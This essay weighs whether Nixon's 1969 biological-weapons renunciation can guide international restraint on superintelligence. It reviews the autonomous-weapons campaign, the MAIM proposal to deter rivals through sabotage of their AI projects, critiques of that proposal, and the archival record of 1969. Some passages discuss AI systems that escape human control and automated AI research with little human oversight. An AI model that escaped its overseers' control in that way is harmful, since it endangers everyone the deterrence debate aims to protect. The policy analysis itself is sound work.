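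Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, gives scientists more credit. Its introduction attributes Nixon's later decision on toxins to "one man", Meselson. That seems too much credit for one adviser, especially as Nixon had already renounced biological weapons and only had toxins left to settle. The broader claim that scientists' advocacy can produce a ban is more plausible if it means that scientists can supply the argument for a ban that events have already made politicians want.

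The campaign against autonomous weapons tried many of the same tactics. Nearly 27,000 people besides the researchers signed the 2015 letter. Russell led a delegation to the White House. In 2017, with money from the Future of Life Institute, he and a team of film-makers produced *Slaughterbots*, in which an arms company shows off tiny killer drones and unknown attackers use them on members of Congress and students. Millions of people watched it. When Russell presented his case in Geneva that November, the Russian ambassador angrily called it science fiction and said that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. A Turkish manufacturer had already unveiled such a weapon that year. According to a UN report that Russell cites, drones of the same model hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

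By late 2019 some campaigners were looking for a compromise. Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of the weapons to his house, where they discussed banning only small weapons that could kill people in large numbers. They had a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell thought such a ban would be better than nothing, but he believed that the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they were morally simple, and that manufacturers would keep pushing against a limit based on weight.

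Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the Geneva conference of November 2026. Any single state could block a decision there. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed because Russia objected, and the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they have until 2028 and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin this year.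 Tegmark complained that governments had settled for a fourteenth year of talking about the weapons.

This is discouraging for anyone who relies on the BWC, mostly because Washington and Moscow resisted a treaty in 2026, while Brazil, Austria, Mexico and other states with little stake in the weapons pressed for one. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had put identical drafts of the biological treaty before the Geneva conference. Campaigners can still go to the General Assembly, which does not need unanimity, or negotiate separately, as opponents of landmines did. A treaty without the main military powers would be worth having, but it would not be an agreement between rivals.

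Campaigners against autonomous weapons had a strong argument that the weapons would be cheap and would spread. But they could not argue, as Meselson did about biological weapons before the Senate in 1969, that a country with nuclear bombs had no use for them. Armies have seen drones used in Ukraine and want better ones. An advocate could fairly point out that 47 years passed between the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the BWC, so fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons prove little. However, people who expect superintelligence soon can't wait that long.

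### What the treaty argument takes for granted

The case for an AI treaty relies on its own claims about the past. Its supporters assume that Washington and Moscow each gave something up by signing the BWC, although the United States had already renounced its germ weapons. They also assume that the signatories complied, or at least built fewer weapons than they otherwise would have. Critics raised the Soviet Union's cheating with the Red Lines organisers soon after the launch. The BWC's value as a model for agreement between enemies on AI also depends on whether it could work without inspectors, or whether American leaders signed it because they did not much mind if it failed.

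Javorsky's argument holds only if the ban itself protected biology's reputation, but secrecy, regulation and biologists' own caution could each have done so. Russell's holds only if the warning about cheap weapons changed Nixon's mind, but it may have reached him when his advisers saw little reason to keep biological weapons. Tegmark's claim that the world avoided an arms race assumes that the superpowers would otherwise have had one, even though many of their own officers disliked the weapons.

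## Writers who doubt that states will hold back unforced

Many people who think superintelligence is dangerous do not expect fear alone to stop a government that believes its rival is about to build it. Some want to add a threat of force. Others would let a few powerful states keep the technology and stop everyone else from getting it. Some sceptics think governments are nowhere near ready to agree on anything.

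### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, states do not bid for AI dominance because they expect their rivals to sabotage any attempt.

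The argument starts with how a project looks to a rival. Suppose an American company is close to superintelligence and China is well behind. If the Americans succeed and keep control, they will command a huge workforce of AI scientists and engineers, which might soon design missile defences or cyberweapons that make China's nuclear arsenal useless. If they lose control, the system could threaten China as much as the United States. Either outcome endangers China, so its leaders have a reason to wreck the project before it is finished, however good they think the American engineers are.

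In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could begin by corrupting a training run, go on to open cyberattacks and bombing, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this an escalation ladder. They want governments to explain the steps to one another in advance, so that a rival can recognise a small attack as a warning and back down.

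They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They think this is the most likely way for one country to leap ahead of the others. It is also a likely way to lose control, because people would supervise very little of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state bidding for total dominance is the aggressor, so a rival that sabotages the attempt is defending itself.

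*Superintelligence Strategy* calls a voluntary moratorium toothless. Supporters of a moratorium expect the major powers to pause once tests show that a model has dangerous abilities, such as hacking. But armies want those abilities, so generals may well welcome test results that alarm safety researchers. If neither side could check on the other, each would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work, and a treaty with no force behind it would soon collapse.

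This is an argument against unenforced agreements, but it leaves room for enforced ones. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as the most likely way to reach them. States would begin with their own spies and saboteurs, then move on to inspections of data centres, which they would have little reason to allow unless they already feared sabotage.

### The risk a government will run

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect rivalry to make governments reckless. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. They contrast such officials with Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the wartime atomic bomb project. By their account, Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

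A rough calculation shows how a government could arrive at a double-digit figure. Suppose it believes that losing control would be twice as bad as a rival's victory, that it would win if it raced, and that its rival would run the same risk of losing control. Suppose also that it wants to win only to avoid defeat. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival will race even if it holds back, racing looks better as long as the risk of losing control is below one in three. If it puts that chance at one in ten, the limit drops to about one in twenty.

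A government will accept less risk if it has good reason to expect its rival to stop, whether because of a treaty or a threat of sabotage. How bad it thinks a catastrophe would be matters just as much. If a government thought its rival equally likely to stop or carry on, and considered losing control of AI a hundred times as bad as defeat, it would stop once the risk of losing control reached about one in a hundred. People who appeal to self-interest are in effect trying to persuade governments that losing control would be far worse than defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect them to succeed in time.

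### What 1969 could add to a deterrence argument

The deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* draws on nuclear-age history, including mutual assured destruction and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable by limiting missile defences. It also draws on Open Skies, an arrangement under which states let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory from the air. The chapter does not use the 1969 renunciation. Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention it in their later defence of MAIM, and neither do the critics who dispute whether MAIM would work.

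The renunciation could support one of their premises, that a great power can come to see a technology as a danger to everyone, including its owner. If the United States and China both feared a loss of control, each would find the other's threat of sabotage easier to believe, and the country that stopped would have less reason to feel cheated. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even a state's allies to be alarmed if it began an intelligence recursion, because they too would suffer if it lost control.

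Nobody threatened to bomb Fort Detrick or Pine Bluff if the United States kept making anthrax, so Nixon's 1969 decision cannot show that threats produce restraint. If anything, it counts against the claim that states will stop only under pressure. People who make that claim could answer that a country with nuclear weapons had little to lose by giving up biological ones, which would make 1969 a poor guide to superintelligence.

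The argument from self-interest fails if a government is confident that it can control its own system. MAIM does address this weakness, because a rival may still attack, either because it doubts the builders' competence or because it thinks they will succeed.

A government that backed down under threat might also give a different reason in public. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could yield to Chinese threats while saying it had slowed down over its own safety worries. Outsiders might then mistake a forced slowdown for a voluntary one and cite it as another case like the 1969 renunciation.

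### Whether the threat would work

David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Abecassis argues that MAIM's threat would fail, but he does not object to threats as such.

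The first three conditions concern the red line, the point at which a rival would attack. A state must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is. Abecassis doubts that automated AI research meets these conditions. AI speeds up AI researchers a little more each year, so a country could advance without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Developers, who know more than a foreign spy would, cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and they often make a model more capable after training it.

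He also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state that cannot see whether its rival has crossed the line needs inspections before its threat can be effective.

The next two conditions are that a state must be able and willing to carry out its threat. Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. In two tabletop exercises he describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and development slowed but did not stop. He admits the sample is small.

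Delay may not satisfy Abecassis's sixth condition, that the threatened loss must outweigh the gain. A government may tolerate a great deal of sabotage if the gain is permanent dominance. The last condition is that leaders must weigh gains and losses at all, and Abecassis sees arguments both ways, because uncertainty could make them cautious or desperate. He would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the building of large data centres, which outsiders can watch more easily. That would also delay some of the benefits of AI, and it amounts to a ban on advanced AI that states enforce on one another.

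Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also say that a vague red line can deter. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how devastating it would have to be. The comparison is loose, because a national power failure is obvious, whereas a company could automate its research without any outward sign.

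Other critics at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had argued that a state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or suffered the attack, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can apply only to the riskiest methods, leaving the rival free to pursue safer ones. That answers the objection, but a state that stops short of automated research has accepted a limit on how it develops AI, and it could still reach superintelligence more slowly.

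One of those critics was Michael Mazarr, whose earlier work on deterrence Abecassis used for his list of conditions. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also fears that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia and start a war over a misreading. Such mistakes happen. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan on evidence that included a soil sample, a case that James Lewis of CEPA recalls as an error. (Lewis describes it as a suspected biological weapons site, though American officials had spoken of an ingredient for nerve agent.)

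Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither superpower could gain by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would keep investing in AI, gather better intelligence about the other, and protect its infrastructure against accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also written for RAND, likewise want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage attack while it continues to progress. Mazarr uses the word "restraint" mainly for restraint in attacking AI projects and in using AI against others, and he does not ask anyone to stop building AI.

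His case rests on an expectation that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete power over another. He concedes that a single sharp threshold could push leaders towards violence. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research would create such a threshold.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely the threat of sabotage is to restrain the leader in AI, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States reached superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give the threat about a 25 per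 cent chance of working. The numbers are personal judgements, but they show that the threat restrains the United States only if several uncertain steps all happen. He also thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones, which would make it easier for the United States to agree.

Deterrence also has to succeed before anyone loses control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence depends on an adversary that can perceive threats and change course to avoid punishment, and that an AI system that had escaped human control might do neither. The paper recommends preparing teams and resources in advance for that emergency. Governments can't threaten an epidemic. In both cases, they can deter the people who might cause the disaster, but once it begins they can only try to contain it.

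### Keeping the technology to a few states

The political scientist Robert Trager raises a different objection to a voluntary ban in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* (2022), a reply to Russell's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and its appeal to Nixon's decision. Trager says that major powers generally do not give up developing militarily important technologies for which they have no substitute. They could accept the Biological Weapons Convention because they had nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons will probably do things no other weapon can, so he expects the major powers to keep them, and smaller powers to do the same if they fear their rivals will.

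He would instead put non-proliferation first and norms against use second. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, he argues for authorising a small number of states to develop autonomous weapons and even stockpile them. Those states would have a reason to police everyone else, since their privilege would be worth less if the weapons spread. Countries that went without would receive security guarantees from stronger states. He thinks the time to do this may be limited, because governments can prevent know-how from spreading more easily than they can eliminate it afterwards. He also suggests a ban on simple autonomous weapons that many countries could make, which the most advanced powers might support because it would preserve their lead.

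Trager notes that some scholars blame the existing nuclear regime for spreading the bomb, because countries that promised not to build one received civilian nuclear technology in return. He calls the biological treaty an easier case and credits it with making biological weapons less important in world affairs, even though the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. Scientists could no longer admit to working on the weapons, and Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to have any. He acknowledges that nobody can be sure what would have happened without the treaty.

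If Trager's rule is right, the renunciation does little to support the case for the United States giving up superintelligence, because superintelligence would presumably do many things no other technology can. But the rule is hard to test, since someone who believes it can nearly always find a substitute for whatever a state gave up. A fair test would need a way to judge, before the state decides, whether a substitute is good enough.

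Non-proliferation also deals with only part of the danger. It would help with Meselson's worry that cheap weapons spread to everybody, but a state with permission to build superintelligence could still lose control of it. Fewer builders might race less, though two would be enough for a race. Trager treats AI systems with the wrong aims as a problem separate from proliferation, in which competition tempts developers to cut corners on safety, and he says the most effective international solution is difficult to determine.

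Another reply to Russell, published beside Trager's in Issues in Science and Technology, comes from a former head of disarmament at the United Nations who helped bring autonomous weapons before the Geneva conference. The diplomat is more hopeful about a ban, and thinks public pressure might produce a treaty but doubts that more years of debate will.

### Lewis's conditions for an agreement

Lewis argues that governments would have to meet three conditions before they could agree on AI. First, they must see the same danger. He says Soviet and American leaders, who also remembered the Second World War, could negotiate after the Cuban Missile Crisis because they shared a fear of nuclear war. Second, they must agree that the danger calls for joint action. Lewis thinks China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. Third, they must keep the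 talks small, because each additional participant makes agreement harder.

The last of these conditions conflicts with the approach of the Red Lines campaign, which launched its appeal at the United Nations. Lewis says the UN is the wrong place to begin because its membership is too diffuse. He also doesn't want technology companies to negotiate as equals of states. He thinks an agreement without China would have limited value, but he warns that Beijing might negotiate mainly to slow the Americans down. In past talks on conventional arms, he says, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

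These conditions apply to agreements, so the biological treaty is a better test of them than the renunciation. The treaty meets them only in part. The superpowers settled its main terms between themselves first, but no biological equivalent of the Cuban crisis had frightened them. Either a shared fright is less necessary than Lewis thinks, or governments can do without one when they place little value on what they are giving up.

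Lewis doubts the biological comparison for another reason. He writes that AI may help people design better biological weapons, but that the weapons would be as hard to use as ever. As evidence, he wrongly says that nobody has used them except in a salad bar and a subway car. The Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The deaths on the Tokyo subway in 1995 came from sarin, a chemical weapon. His general point still holds, since states have seldom used biological weapons even when they had them.

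If he is right, AI lacks the features that made biological weapons easy to renounce, since people use it every day without harming themselves. Lewis would therefore start by amending the existing treaties on weapons that AI might improve. He suggests that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders pledge not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, though he thinks this unlikely for now. This approach would address misuse, but not the danger that worries most people who want a ban on superintelligence, which is a system that acts against its makers.

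### Whether anyone can define an AI weapon

The other kind of agreement Lewis considers would limit what AI systems can do. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, states similarly restrict missile exports based on range and payload, with the strictest rules for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Lewis thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose thresholds that would last, and he suspects that commentators and members of Congress like blanket bans because they don't have to work out which risks matter.

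In an online discussion of what arms control can teach AI governance, one writer argued that a complete ban on "AI weapons" was unlikely because nobody could say exactly what the term meant. A reader answered that governments could ban research on autonomous weapons and research devoted to creating AGI without restricting machine learning that classifies images or generates text. The reader added that a system designed to find and destroy targets on its own is plainly a weapon, and should be no harder to tell from civilian technology than a germ weapon is from medical biology.

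That is a good answer for autonomous weapons, which a law could define by their purpose. It works much less well for AGI. The reader's own example is out of date because the companies trying to build AGI now start from text generators, so the ban faces Ball's problem of choosing which model to forbid. Asking about purpose wouldn't help either, because the companies can truthfully say that they are building general systems for science and business.

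The reader accepted that people do not generally think of AGI as a weapon, but expected this to change, because its developers describe it as the most powerful technology ever and parts of the American military and intelligence services are interested in it. The reader thought this change would make a ban easier to imagine. It might also make a ban harder to obtain, because a government that saw AGI as a decisive weapon would be more reluctant to give it up.

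## Whether uncontrollability was the reason in 1969

Nixon told the public that he was renouncing biological weapons because their consequences might be uncontrollable, but presidents choose their public reasons with an audience in mind. If fear of losing control caused the decision, we would expect the officials who prepared it to have raised that fear in private too. Many of their papers are now public, and *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the two main meetings and the briefing papers for them, with Mauroni's comments. Mauroni directed an Air Force centre that studied unconventional weapons, and he defends chemical and biological weapons more warmly than most people who write about 1969.

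The minutes are note-takers' summaries, so they may omit things. Nixon's and Kissinger's memoirs do not supply anything missing, because neither mentions the decision, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

### How the review began

On 30 April 1969, Laird asked Kissinger for a review, writing that he expected growing criticism of the administration's chemical and biological programmes. Morton Halperin, one of Kissinger's aides, backed an early study, and Kissinger ordered one on 28 May. The review was meant to deal with a political problem, regardless of its findings about biological weapons.

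At the start of July the Senate Armed Services Committee removed the Pentagon's requested funding for developing new chemical and biological agents and delivery systems, the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Chemical Warfare U.S. Bid To Cut Programme*. Laird wanted to protect the chemical programme. That summer he told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it treated two separate programmes as one. According to the State Department calendar, he also wrote a note by hand reminding an assistant secretary that he had requested the study himself and was "most interested in it".

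His department still sent in its contribution late, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep all of the chemical and biological weapons programs. On 17 October their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, sent Laird a memo recommending vigorous offensive and defensive research and development on both kinds of weapon and opposing any declaration that the United States would not use them first. The Defense Department withdrew the paper that the Chiefs had prepared for the review, but the departments' joint report included their position as a minority view.

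The President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists who advised the White House, had reached the opposite conclusion over the summer and recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the stocks and build no new ones. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent this advice to Kissinger on 22 October and said he agreed with it. He also urged Kissinger to publicise the decision widely if Nixon accepted the advice, because the government's earlier muddle had left a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

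### What officials said about control

Kissinger chaired a meeting of senior officials on 30 October to prepare the options. Summing up the case against lethal biological weapons, he said that the United States would take time to notice a germ attack and more time to strike back, and that its own germs would then take days to make anyone ill. It also had less need for them because it had nuclear weapons. A Dr McRae added that the armed forces would probably choose germs only in rare circumstances, because of the incubation period and because nobody could be sure how people would react to them.

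Others at the meeting thought the weapons would work very well. Admiral Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs, said they would be highly effective against civilians. Another official said American experiments had shown that germs would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building.

Kissinger himself raised the danger of spread, asking whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not reach Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared, and warned that a strict nuclear arms agreement might leave the United States facing Soviet germ weapons that it could not match. Later, when the group turned to chemical agents that disable people without killing them, McRae said an effective one would be more useful than its biological equivalent because it would act quickly, have predictable effects and not be contagious. He was treating predictability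 as part of a weapon's military usefulness.

The joint report of 10 November gave three arguments against keeping a lethal biological capability. The first, that "control of the area of effect" was uncertain, is the closest the departments came to Nixon's public rationale. But a footnote weakens it considerably, stating that although the weapons needed large safety zones, tests suggested that users could control them in anything short of a strategic attack. The other two arguments were that the United States did not need lethal germs to deter a germ attack and that keeping them would make arms control harder.

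Nixon also gave up incapacitating germs. The report treats these separately, and none of its arguments against them concerns control. It argues that they would probably deter nobody, that most countries would consider it illegal to use them first, and that an enemy in the middle of a war might not stop to check whether the germs were lethal.

Kissinger's notes for the October meeting called the effectiveness and controllability of biological weapons "admittedly questionable", according to the U.S. State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. He raised both doubts together again in his 17 November memorandum to Nixon, after arguing that nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic germ attack. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep only defensive research, and Kissinger recommended the same.

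### The meeting of 18 November

The National Security Council met for an hour and three quarters. Nixon opened by calling chemical and biological warfare a "difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, brought a briefing that described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities as very limited.

Wheeler argued that the main value of the biological programme was deterrence. Its stocks came to pounds rather than tons, and it cost about $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but reopening the plant after a closure would take two or three years. Without biological weapons of its own, he said, the United States would have to answer a biological attack with a massive conventional or nuclear strike.

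DuBridge thought a biological attack might take two weeks to show itself and a reply another two. He then made the only remark in the minutes that resembles Nixon's later announcement: "We don't know how it spreads and we are unsure about possible epidemics." He concluded that biological weapons had little value for retaliation and that the country would do better to reply with chemical weapons than with nuclear ones.

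Wheeler conceded almost at once. He said the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like to see a minimal defensive research programme. This was far from the policy he had sent Laird a month earlier, and it removed the only serious opposition.

Laird told the meeting that they were "falling into a bad trap" by treating chemical and biological weapons together, because people who opposed biological warfare then opposed chemical warfare as well. He thought that chemical weapons were necessary for deterrence and that biological weapons had no deterrent value. The night before, he had told Kissinger by telephone that biological research could win support but biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone".

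Nixon said little about the weapons themselves. He agreed that the two programmes needed separating, called the departments' report a poor paper, and suggested moving some of the research to the health department, which would relax the scientists. He said public relations were very important and asked for a positive statement presenting the decision as an example of the right leadership. The minutes do not record him mentioning epidemics, future generations or uncontrollable weapons. He may have thought about them, or the note-taker may have left them out. But within a week the administration had turned doubts about the range of a germ cloud into a public warning about global epidemics.

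### Four explanations

Low military value is the explanation with the best evidence. Kissinger, Laird and DuBridge all relied on it, and Wheeler gave up the argument for an offensive programme with little resistance. Spending of $7 million a year was tiny in a defence budget of roughly $80 billion. The stocks, which included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax according to Wampler, were so small that Vannoy said the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal germs. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan note in the National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that the agents also had a limited shelf life. The Army therefore could not make a stockpile and store it for twenty years.

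However, Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* stresses that Nixon ended the programme just as it was reaching fruition after 25 years of work. Most of the research was already paid for, and Wheeler was asking only for a cheap plant on standby. One could think the weapons were worth seven million dollars a year as insurance, as the Chiefs at first did.

Nuclear weapons made biological weapons easier to give up. On 30 October, an official imagined using germs as a strategic weapon, but added that the United States would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why it would need the germs. Mauroni calls this argument popular but insufficient. He asks whether a president who could not reply in kind to a germ attack on American troops would really escalate to nuclear war. His objection is fair, and the Council's answer was partly that the country would still have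 nerve gas. After giving up biological weapons, the United States could still threaten an enemy with mass death using nuclear weapons or nerve gas.

Nuclear weapons are also evidence against uncontrollability as a sufficient reason for renouncing a weapon. Fallout drifts across borders, nobody could be sure that a nuclear war would stop once it started, and the effects might harm future generations. Nixon could have described the hydrogen bomb in much the same words he used for biological weapons, but he kept it because it was far too useful to give up.

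Public and congressional pressure explains the timing better than any military argument. The weapons had been slow and unpredictable for 25 years, but no president had ended the programme. By 1969, senators, scientists and newspapers had begun asking about it. The White House also saw a political benefit. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger brief the staff on it and other achievements to show that Lyndon Johnson "couldn't have gotten" them. According to Wampler's account of the meeting, Nixon thought it would give the liberals on his own staff something to think about.

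Some of that pressure was moral. Robert McElroy's *Morality and American Foreign Policy* (1992), which uses the 1969 decision as a case study, argues that moral norms influence governments through leaders' consciences, public opinion and concern for a country's reputation abroad. The minutes partly support this. On 30 October, Kissinger asked whether the United States would refrain on moral grounds from using germs first even if it could do so secretly, and Laird plainly thought that no politician could defend biological warfare by name. People who find germ weapons disgusting may want to get rid of them even if engineers could control them perfectly.

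The diplomatic benefits were secondary. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, had complained to Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy. Strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki on 17 November, the day before the Council met, and a gesture on biological weapons could do no harm there. But Ronald Spiers of the State Department told the October meeting that the British draft treaty was not a high priority. Officials reasoned that if the country was going to limit itself anyway, it might as well support a treaty that would limit others. Kissinger recommended supporting it only in principle, so that the administration would gain political benefits while it settled questions such as verification. This fits Bidgood and Revill's finding that a step a government takes for its own reasons can still be useful abroad.

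Some evidence, mostly from the scientists, suggests that uncontrollability was a reason. DuBridge mentioned epidemics to the Council, and Kissinger had asked about them in October. The departments also mentioned uncertain control in their report. But nobody in the minutes argues that the country should give up a useful weapon because it might harm Americans. When officials brought up control, they usually added that biological weapons were also ineffective.

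Historians have generally treated these explanations as complementary. Tucker reported by the mid-1980s that the review found no compelling military advantage in the weapons, and his later work with Mahan for the National Defense University considers the public controversy alongside that finding. David Goldman's *The Generals and the Germs* (2009) covers the Army leadership's side of the review. Wheeler's retreat in the Cabinet Room suggests why the generals matter. If the Chiefs had defended biological weapons the way they were ready to defend nerve gas, Nixon would have faced a much harder choice.

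### Meselson's part

Meselson probably did more than anyone else outside the government to bring the scientists' doubts to Nixon's advisers. According to *Advice and Dissent*, Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book on scientists in politics, his government work began in 1963, when Paul Doty, a senior Harvard chemist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, introduced him to it. Meselson was then known for experiments on how DNA copies itself. In 1969 Kissinger, his former Harvard colleague, was running the National Security Council staff.

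Meselson gave Kissinger studies on the high risk and limited usefulness of germ weapons. He also sent him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's new novel about a lethal microbe from space that scientists struggle to contain. Kissinger thanked him on 23 June, according to a letter listed in the Meselson Archive, but the letter doesn't show that Kissinger read the book or that it made the White House worry about uncontrollability.

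In his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that spring, Meselson argued that the government should settle an overall policy first and derive particular decisions from it, rather than decide weapon by weapon or situation by situation. This was shrewd, because there would always be some situation in which a particular germ seemed useful. Vannoy gave such an example in October, when he proposed a germ that would give the defenders of an island a high fever for a week or ten days.

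Meselson also took part in a symposium at the National Academy of Sciences in October, a month before the decision. The proceedings, *Symposium on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (Meselson, Bunn and colleagues, 1970), came out in January with Nixon's announcement included, and Meselson's foreword noted the credit that the science advisers had received. They deserved it, but their advice combined several arguments. Meselson had always stressed that the weapons were cheap and would spread to other countries. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could get germ weapons before it could get nuclear ones, but nobody repeated the point at the Council meeting in November.

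### Chemical weapons

If public pressure had dictated the policy, chemical weapons should have been the first that Nixon gave up. The controversy started mainly because of a chemical accident that killed sheep in Utah. In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American depot on Okinawa. Protesters also objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which Nixon did not restrict. In a report carried by the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists early in 1970, an anti-war research group complained that his speech required "virtually no change" in the use of chemical weapons in Vietnam.

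Laird's "bad trap" helps explain this. The administration could hope to keep its chemical weapons by giving up biological weapons, which nobody would defend. Mauroni reads the minutes this way, and thinks the plan failed because Congress kept treating the two programmes as one and made it hard to modernise the chemical arsenal. Public pressure may therefore have helped cause the renunciation, even though that pressure was mostly about something else.

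The test is less good at telling uncontrollability apart from low military value, because both predict that the United States would keep gas and give up germs. The Chiefs had detailed plans for chemical warfare. Vannoy put the need at eight tons per division per day in a war with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, but had nothing comparable for germs. Wheeler believed that having gas deterred an enemy from using it. He told the Council that no country had ever started using gas against an enemy that also had it, which is poor history, since Germany and the Allies both had gas for most of the First World War and kept using it.

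Gas isn't easy to control either. British chlorine blew back over British trenches at Loos in 1915, and the sheep killed in Utah were grazing outside the test site. A supporter of the uncontrollability rationale can answer that these failures end by themselves because gas disperses, whereas germs can multiply. That difference is real, and superintelligence would be closer to germs. But officials in 1969 said gas was quick, fairly predictable and useful for deterrence, rather than pointing to this difference.

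### Toxins

Toxins are a clearer test of whether uncontrollability was the reason, because they cannot cause an epidemic. If fear of runaway disease were the whole explanation, the United States could have kept toxins under the rules for chemical weapons. That seemed possible in the weeks after the announcement, when officials disagreed about whether toxins counted as chemical or biological agents and the *New York Times* reported the dispute.

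Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff wrote in a memorandum of 18 December that the toxin stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of the staphylococcal toxin, and tiny research samples of shellfish poison and snake venom. Even the Joint Chiefs thought only the staphylococcal toxin deserved further research. The toxins were therefore easy to give up, for much the same reason as the germs.

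The problem with toxins was that producing them in quantity meant growing bacteria, so the Army would have needed a biological factory at Pine Bluff just after the President had promised to stop making biological weapons. *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)* proposed a compromise in February 1970 that would still let the Pentagon develop toxins if chemists learned to synthesise them like any other compound. DuBridge thought this would satisfy most critics because the military would clearly not need a biological plant. The White House went further and renounced toxins regardless of how they were made.

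Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, which do not spread from person to person, apparently to keep his policy simple and believable. This weakens the case that uncontrollability determined which weapons he renounced. Fear of epidemics may still have driven the November decision, with toxins added because a partial renunciation would have looked dishonest. The argument over toxins came three months later, when the administration already had a public promise to protect.

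In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had violated the ban by keeping a small store of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler suggests that such revelations may have encouraged the Soviet Union to continue its own programme.

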